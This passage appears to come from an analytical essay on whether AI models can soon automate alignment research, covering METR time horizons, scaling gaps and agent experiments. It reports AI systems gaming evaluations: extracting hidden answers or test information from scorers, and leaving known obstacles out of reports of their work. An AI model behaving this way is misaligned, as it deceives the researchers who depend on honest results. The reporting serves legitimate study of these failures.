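A larger omission is that Epoch measures a benchmark's difficulty by how hard it is for other AI models, not for people. Skills that every model lacks barely affect the index, and skills without a benchmark don't affect it at all. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

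### Uneven compared with people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult on ten broad cognitive abilities taken from psychology, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Mathematics rose from 4 points out of 10 to 10, and reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7, but long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, stayed at 0. The totals mean little by themselves because the equal weights are a choice, and GPT-5 is more than a year old. The separate scores still show that a model can improve greatly overall while one ability stays unchanged.

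The ability to keep learning matters a great deal in research, because someone who has spent a month on a project knows which approaches have already failed. Models can partly make up for lacking this ability by keeping notes.

METR made a similar comparison using time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for several kinds of work from existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of around an hour or more in most coding and reasoning tests, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer through its screen. Horizons in the strongest and weakest areas differed by a factor of more than 100. METR thought poor tools might explain part of the weakness at computer use.

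A gap of that size matters even if both skills improve equally fast, which would keep the ratio between them constant. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, the weaker skill would reach any given horizon more than two years after the stronger one.

METR's figures for computer use are out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The 40 minutes is the model's own working time, so it can't be converted into a time horizon, which is based on the time a skilled person would need.

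Uneven ability can also mislead the people who work with a model. In a field experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 management consultants. On a set of 18 tasks, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and got much higher ratings from graders. On another task, diagnosing a company's problem from a spreadsheet and interview notes, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it.

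Because the researchers designed that task to be hard for GPT-4, the result doesn't show how common such tasks were. GPT-4 is also now obsolete. But the result does show that experienced professionals can fail to notice when a model that has just helped them is misleading them.

### Do gaps close with scale?

If weak skills caught up as models grew, a forecaster could mostly ignore how uneven today's models are. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* by training 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections: CommonPile (openly licensed text), DCLM (filtered web pages) and Nemotron-CC (web pages mixed with text that a model has rephrased). They used between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations per model and varied model size at each level of compute so that they could compare the best model at each level.

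Ordinary scaling laws track the error on one kind of text. Held and colleagues tracked the ratio between the errors on two kinds:

*G*(*F*) = *γ*·*F*^(Δ*β*)

*F* is the compute, *G* is the error on the weaker subject divided by the error on the stronger one, and *γ* sets the size of the initial gap. Δ*β* is the stronger subject's rate of improvement minus the weaker one's. As compute grows, the gap closes if Δ*β* is negative and widens if Δ*β* is positive, even though the model is getting better at both subjects.

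Closing a gap this way can take a very large increase in compute. If each tenfold increase cuts a model's error by 11% in its strong subject and 15% in its weak one, the ratio of the weak subject's error to the strong subject's falls by about 4.5% each time. If the weak subject's error starts 30% higher, the model would need about 500,000 times as much compute to close the gap.

School and university subjects converged much faster than that. The table shows how far the models' performance in other MMLU subjects lagged behind their performance in STEM, at the lowest and highest compute.

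| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → under 5% | 16% → under 5% | 19% → under 5% |
| DCLM | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → level |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → level | 8% → level |

The gaps shrank on all three collections, even though web pages contain little good text on law and philosophy. This is the study's best evidence that scale evens models out.

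Scale affected national varieties of English differently. With each tenfold increase in compute, written Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5% on American English, while Sri Lankan English lost 0.5 to 0.9% and Nigerian English lost 0.3 to 0.8%. Singaporean English hardly moved. On CommonPile, results for Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but at the highest compute Nigerian English was about 5% behind American English and Singaporean English about 2% behind, a gap that tests of small models alone would not have revealed.

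Models tended to improve faster on language varieties with more speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties. Held and colleagues take this as evidence that the amount of relevant training text affects how fast a skill improves. Making the models larger changed the gaps between varieties, but training a model of fixed size on more text barely did.

They also measured how likely the models were to agree with statements expressing risky attitudes. Larger models became more likely to agree with statements about improving or copying themselves and gaining influence. Agreement with statements about scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell slightly. These models had only learned to predict text, so their answers are weak evidence of how a trained assistant would act.

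These results all come from small training runs. Chinchilla took nearly 6,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in the study. Held and colleagues did no post-training, and they measured how well models predict text, not how well they do research. Still, their results rule out a general rule that scale closes every gap. If the pattern for English holds elsewhere, alignment research could be one of the skills that fall behind, because models have so little of it to learn from.

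### Why training favours work that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning adds a source of unevenness that pretraining experiments can't capture, because each of the model's attempts has to be marked and some tasks are much harder to mark than others. Software can mark a program or a sum for almost nothing. If an expert had to spend an hour marking each attempt, a million attempts would take about 500 working years. Developers can train another model to do the marking, but then the first model learns to produce whatever the marker scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

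Progress on Epoch's index sped up at about the time this kind of training became common. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year after April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The timing fits the explanation, but developers were also changing many other things.

Recent models seem uneven in the way this explanation predicts. In *AI #196*, a weekly summary from November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. He also calls AI models remarkably bad at writing, although Hendrycks and colleagues had already given GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. A model can therefore pass the tests for a skill and still do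 it in a way that readers dislike.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's impression, and other users' reactions support it, but nobody has measured it. One would expect this pattern if developers had relied heavily on AI graders for tasks that software can't check.

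### How fast a weakness can disappear

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

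Those results come from the foundation's standard software, which treats every developer's model alike. On the same day in September, the foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context (the text that a model can see at one time). The model then scored 99.9%, the figure given in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The model was the same both times, so the extra 37 points came from elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and other software that draw out what a model can do.

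Extending a line through the scores up to March would have predicted scores still near zero in September. As with rare successes on hard tasks, a score near zero gave very little indication of how far away the skill was. The two September results also show that a test with poorly suited software can make a model look incapable of something it can already do. A laboratory that relied on such tests to decide when to prepare for automated research would start too late.

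It is less clear that GPT-6 Astra has become good at learning unfamiliar things in general. Reinforcement learning should work well on puzzles, because a developer can make many of them for practice and each one shows whether the player has won. How much of the improvement came from such practice is unclear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, but GPT-6 Astra had not yet come out.

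### Where the skills of research fall

Models' strongest measured skills include writing code and solving well-defined math problems. Following a set scientific procedure may be becoming another. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra leads all other models on a test of scientific research workflows. But that doesn't show it works as well as a scientist, and Hong's result is a reason to doubt that benchmark leaders can do a whole job unsupervised.

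Models appear to be weaker at reporting results faithfully. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A research team can lose weeks if a model doesn't mention that half of its runs crashed. In alignment research, such an omission could also make a dangerous model look safe.

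None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can choose a good research question or tell what a surprising result implies, so it is an inference that models are relatively weak at these skills. The inference is plausible because there are no automatic checks to train against and few good examples to learn from. The general factor is evidence against it, because if models have one underlying ability, research judgement should rise with the index even if nobody trains for it.

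If the skills are mostly separate, research judgement will improve only when a developer trains models specifically for it, and the index could climb for years without showing when that will happen. The evidence so far slightly favours separate skills, but it comes from comparing developers' models on coding and mathematics, and developers can use automatic checks to train models in both. A more direct test would be to ask models to predict the results of unpublished experiments and check whether their accuracy rises with their index scores.

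## What does the length of tasks that models complete say about research?

An alignment team can't tell from a score on Epoch's index which work it can hand over to models. Time horizons look more useful because they are measured in hours of skilled human work. If an experiment takes a researcher a week, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when models will complete week-long tasks. The trend on METR's software tasks is steep and fairly regular. But the best models have reached the longest tasks that METR's main suite can measure well, and OpenAI's records of its own research suggest much shorter horizons on real work.

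### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in 2 and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours. When it has no reliable human times, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

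Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often on longer tasks. To describe how fast success falls off, METR (2026) fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the predicted success rate on a task of length *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the fraction in brackets is 1 and *p* is one half. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit each model's results.

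With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 0.6, the formula predicts these success rates:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

Solving the formula for an 80% success rate gives a length of *h*·(1/4)^(1/*β*), which is about 71 minutes in this example. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. Halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% means raising the odds from 1 to 4, which takes more than three halvings. If *β* were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be 3.8 hours. The example is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

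The same formula would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but that figure is not credible. According to METR (2026), measuring that horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with almost no scoring errors.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's reliability can vary widely from task to task. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is around its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team that learns which tasks fall into which group can get more out of a model than the average suggests.

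METR also counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system can be a long task because each fix reveals a new problem. Leike hoped to give models small, self-contained pieces of alignment research and combine the answers. A horizon of a few hours may be enough for much of the research if it can be divided this way, but models will need a far longer horizon if each experiment depends on the results of the last ten.

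### From four minutes to twelve hours

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models, with their 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
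| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

All rows but the last are from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

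As a result, the trend became steeper. Since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had penalised steep curves. The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the horizons in the table for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

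None of this casts much doubt on the long-run trend. The horizon doubled almost eight times from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, so even if METR's estimate for one of those two models were off by a factor of two, the doubling time would change by only about 13%. The faster rate since 2024 is less certain. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, points out that leading models had horizons of one to four hours throughout 2025, a range in which the suite had only 14 tasks.

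### When would models complete a month of work?

Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, is a convenient starting point for extrapolation. The horizon must double about 1.7 times to reach 40 hours, a normal working week, and 3.8 times to reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a working month. The dates below count from early February 2026, when Anthropic released the model.

| Doubling time | Trend since | 40-hour task | 167-hour task |
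|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| 131 days | 2023 | September 2026 | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 2019 | January 2027 | February 2028 |

Two of the three projected dates for a 40-hour task have passed. If the trends held, the best public model in late November 2026 would have a horizon of about 113 hours at the fastest rate, 55 hours at the middle one and 33 hours at the slowest. Even at the slowest rate, the horizon reaches a month of work well before 2030, the year METR's original paper projected, because Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of the long-run trend.

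The forecast date depends as much on the starting point as on the rate. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 66 hours, the top of its interval, the horizon reaches a month of work at the end of July 2026 at the middle rate. If it was 5 hours, it reaches that length at the end of November 2027. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the model was above the earlier trend line and that nobody could tell whether this reflected real acceleration or noise. If it was noise, forecasts that start from this model give dates that are too early.

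These dates also apply only to public models. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR published its report in early November. A company's internal models could reach a given horizon some months before outsiders can measure it.

### Can anyone check the dates?

METR says that none of the tasks in its main suite takes people more than 30 hours, so the suite can't confirm a horizon of 40 hours or longer. Such an estimate would have to come from the shape of the curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

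When a model's 50% horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite, better results on easy tasks can lower it. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, so METR tried changing its results to perfect scores on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon to over 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and with few long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

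A few tasks can also have a large effect. Excluding the tasks whose descriptions are public lowers the same model's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks in which the model tries to reach the best possible value of some measure. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are real. The scores suggest that the jump was largest in research work with a number to optimise, the kind that needs the least judgement.

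The estimated length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete depends almost entirely on how METR (2026) treats its attempts to cheat. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

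| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest and lowest figures differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months at the middle rate. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for behaviour no research team wants. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for judging the model's risks, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend continued.

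By September, METR was testing new models in other ways. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including racing to train a small language model on a limited budget and rating conceptual arguments.

METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

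Longer tasks make it possible in principle to check a 40-hour or 167-hour horizon, and continued exponential growth supports extending the trend. But estimated task lengths are a weak basis for choosing among the three rates. In an analysis of the earlier suite, METR found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length. A factor of 4 is two doublings, or almost nine months at the middle rate. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel out, but they wouldn't if METR tended to overestimate the length of long tasks.

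### Tidy tasks and real work

Even a perfect measurement would describe tasks much tidier than research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences that METR itself lists. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. No task involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

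The human times are also longer than an insider would need. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. A researcher who has worked on the same code for a year might need much less time. A 12-hour horizon could then correspond to only a few hours of that researcher's work.

Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. If models improve at similar rates on tidy and messy tasks, the trend still shows how fast they are improving, and the dates for real work are just later. The best public evidence on whether the rates are similar comes from inside OpenAI.

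### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents complete its research tasks on their own, grouped by how long each task would take a person. The top two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The bottom two come from fitting METR's formula to those figures, with each time band placed at its geometric midpoint.

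| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled about every five months. That is slower than METR's trend since 2023 but faster than its trend since 2019. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Both horizons are rough, because each curve has only two points and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. They could also shift if the mix of tasks changed between March and October.

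This helps to explain a dispute over the same company's data. In September 2026 Naam read an earlier OpenAI chart as showing that the 80% horizon on real research tasks had stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. In November he added that it had grown far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap was widening every month. The rough fit supports him at 80%. With a doubling time of 131 days, the 80% horizon should have tripled between March and October, but it rose by about 30%. His case is much weaker at 50%. The 50% horizon is also shorter on real research tasks than on METR's tasks, but only by a factor of about five, and it has been growing at a rate within the range of METR's long-run trends.

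The difference is likely because agents have become reliable at some kinds of work but still fail at others, even when the task is short. OpenAI reports that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. When a set of tasks mixes such kinds of work, agents fail many of the short tasks and complete many of the long ones, so the fitted curve is shallow. The team can then hand the monitoring over to agents and keep doing the other work itself.

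Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on how easily the team can check the result. If a test shows whether a program works, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because the team can run it again when it fails. For work that is hard to check, METR notes that automation may be worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more. Interpretations of safety results are hard to check, so the stagnant 80% horizon is more worrying for alignment.

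The agents are valuable despite their failures. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep them for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A year earlier, alignment managers in Leike's poll at Anthropic had named 10–25% of headcount, though for different tools. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of the agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

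Neither figure measures how much models speed up work. To estimate that from a horizon, METR says, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting a model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that models can take over. A stronger model may need half as many interventions, but each may take longer because the model's mistakes are more complicated.

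### What a horizon for alignment research would need

METR's November update includes two tasks that resemble the fuzzy parts of alignment research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are more relevant to alignment than any number of software tasks. But if models never succeed at designing an evaluation, we can't estimate the task length at which they would succeed half the time.

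Measuring a proper time horizon would require alignment projects of many lengths and a record of how long people take on each. Having three people attempt each of ten projects at each of four lengths (4, 16, 40 and 167 hours) would take about 6,800 hours, or more than three years of one expert's work. The field has few experts, and some attempts would fail. METR was able to time people on only 5 of its 31 longest software tasks, even though qualified people are much easier to find for software.

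Graders would also have to agree on what counts as success. Suppose they mark one attempt in five wrongly, at random. A model with a true success rate of 50% would still score 50%, so its 50% horizon would not change. But a perfect model would score only 80%, so the 80% horizon would be meaningless. Errors in one direction would be worse, because they would change the 50% horizon too. If graders accepted a fifth of the bad work because it was persuasive, and never rejected good work, a true horizon of 12 hours would appear to be 28 hours for a model with the shallow curve from the earlier example. Training models to please graders would make errors in that direction more likely.

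People working on month-long projects usually talk to colleagues and get advice from whoever runs the project, while all of METR's original tasks are self-contained. A model might complete a 167-hour alignment project with a weekly meeting but fail without one, so whoever builds the suite must decide how much help to allow. They must also keep the projects private, since developers can train models on any task that has an agreed scoring method.

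Alignment teams could start with less effort by keeping the kind of record that OpenAI keeps. For each task they give an agent, they would note the kind of work, how long a person would need and whether the result was usable, and ask someone outside the team to regrade a sample. Even if their time estimates were off by a factor of 4, as METR's were, they could see within a few months whether success on interpreting results and choosing experiments is rising at all. They can't learn that from the software horizon, however long it becomes.

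## How much alignment research have models done so far?

Some researchers have tested models by giving them pieces of alignment research to do. In 2023 GPT-4 could carry out narrow steps of a procedure that people had designed. By 2026 agents were inventing training methods that beat researchers' proposals on tasks where a computer could score the results. When other researchers gave one of the same models open-ended questions about AI, experts rejected the papers it wrote.

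### What GPT-4 could do

In 2023, Leike told Filan that GPT-4 had not been very useful for alignment research. He said his team had tried many times, but the model just wasn't smart enough. He hoped to have an automated alignment researcher mostly finished within about three years, by mid-2026, if models were capable enough by then. If they weren't, he thought the problem would also be less urgent.

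His team did find a use for GPT-4 in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A language model contains many small units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every token the model reads. Leike gave the example of a neuron that became active on text about Canada. Nobody has time to examine every neuron in a large model by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do it. Their method, as InfoQ (2023) describes it, has three steps:

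1. GPT-4 looks at a neuron's activations on some text and writes a short explanation, such as "references to Canada".
2. A model uses only that explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives a higher score for a closer match.

The team used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but most of the explanations were poor. According to *Model Behavior*, an article about the work, only about 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had highly accurate explanations. Part of the problem was the neurons themselves. Leike told Filan that most of them don't do anything a person could describe clearly.

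The project also measured how a model's capability affects its usefulness for one alignment task. OpenAI reported that the average score rose as the explaining model became more capable, though GPT-4 still gave worse explanations than people did. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes this improvement as slow and adds that scores fell sharply when researchers tried to explain larger models. Labs mostly want to understand their newest models. If explainers improve slowly while new models quickly become harder to explain, the explanations of each new model could get worse.

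A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Leike called the score a proxy for whether a person would like the explanation, and warned that the explanation might describe only a coincidence. To check the explanation of the Canada neuron, somebody would have to write new text about Canada and similar subjects and see when the neuron activates. GPT-4 could help with this. People at OpenAI designed a procedure in which they asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revised the explanations according to how the neurons responded to them, and they found that scores rose.

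### Learning from a weaker teacher

By 2026, agents could propose a method, write the code, run the experiment and decide what to try next. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave agents a problem more central to alignment.

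People may one day have to train models that are smarter than they are, and some of the feedback they give will be wrong. Wen and colleagues imitated this by having a weak model label training examples for a stronger one. Ideally the strong model learns what the teacher gets right without copying its mistakes. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

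*W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from the teacher's labels, and *C* is the accuracy the strong model would reach with correct labels. If *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%, an *S* of 65% recovers a quarter of the gap.

The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days. They shared code and findings through a forum, and each started from a different vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, after 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

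Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and recovered 0.68. This was a small variation on training on confident labels, which the two researchers had already tried, but it roughly tripled their best score. Another method, which recovered 0.75, kept the examples whose labels agreed with those of similar examples, measuring similarity with the strong model's internal representations. Wen and colleagues described this idea as alien but could still understand it.

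The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Most importantly, the agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test. But the agents cost only $22 an hour, so a laboratory could afford far more hours of work from them than from people.

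Tests on other tasks are a better guide to whether the methods work. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

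The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the strong model's own predictions to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. On the production data, the model's predictions were too weak to correct many labels. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, not 0.97.

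Wen and colleagues suspect that asking for a one-token answer with no reasoning was a poor way to draw out the opinions. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't work at that scale. But the 0.97 comes from two small models, and the study doesn't show that agents can improve a model people use.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which worked. Some agents trained models from many random starting points and kept those that happened to score best.

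In one trick, an agent extracted correct answers from the scoring server by choosing the five examples it was least sure about, changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

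Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. It would have been easy to miss some, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder questions meant to test generalisation. People therefore still had to choose the problem, build data that was hard to game and recognise false successes. Wen and colleagues say they put substantial effort into the datasets but don't say how many hours it took, so we can't calculate a research speed-up from their results.

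Anthropic describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation and says the results don't mean Claude is a general-purpose alignment scientist. But it also suggests that running many experiments could make up for poor research taste (the sense of which ideas are worth trying). That is plausible here because each training run took less than two hours and a server could score the result. It would be much less practical if every idea needed a month-long experiment and a panel of experts to judge the result.

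### Ten failures with benchmarks

Chen and colleagues gave agents a wider range of problems, consisting of ten model failures that benchmarks already measured. These included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful. For each failure, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

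Four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating this cycle:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing how well it works.
3. Send the code to a monitoring model, which rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model's answers.
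4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the score.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share it closes of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of three gaps scores (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 25%. If a method makes no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

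This rule makes it harder to succeed by improving the score on one test without fixing the underlying behaviour. Chen and colleagues showed this danger by scoring one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it is reading. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not seen, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 12%.

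With several benchmarks, the agents made progress on all ten failures, though the gains varied greatly. The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only about 26% for sycophancy. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit in which a model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and then judges the response.

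Some of the methods behind these gains probably also made models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their instruction-following test could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten were due to chance.

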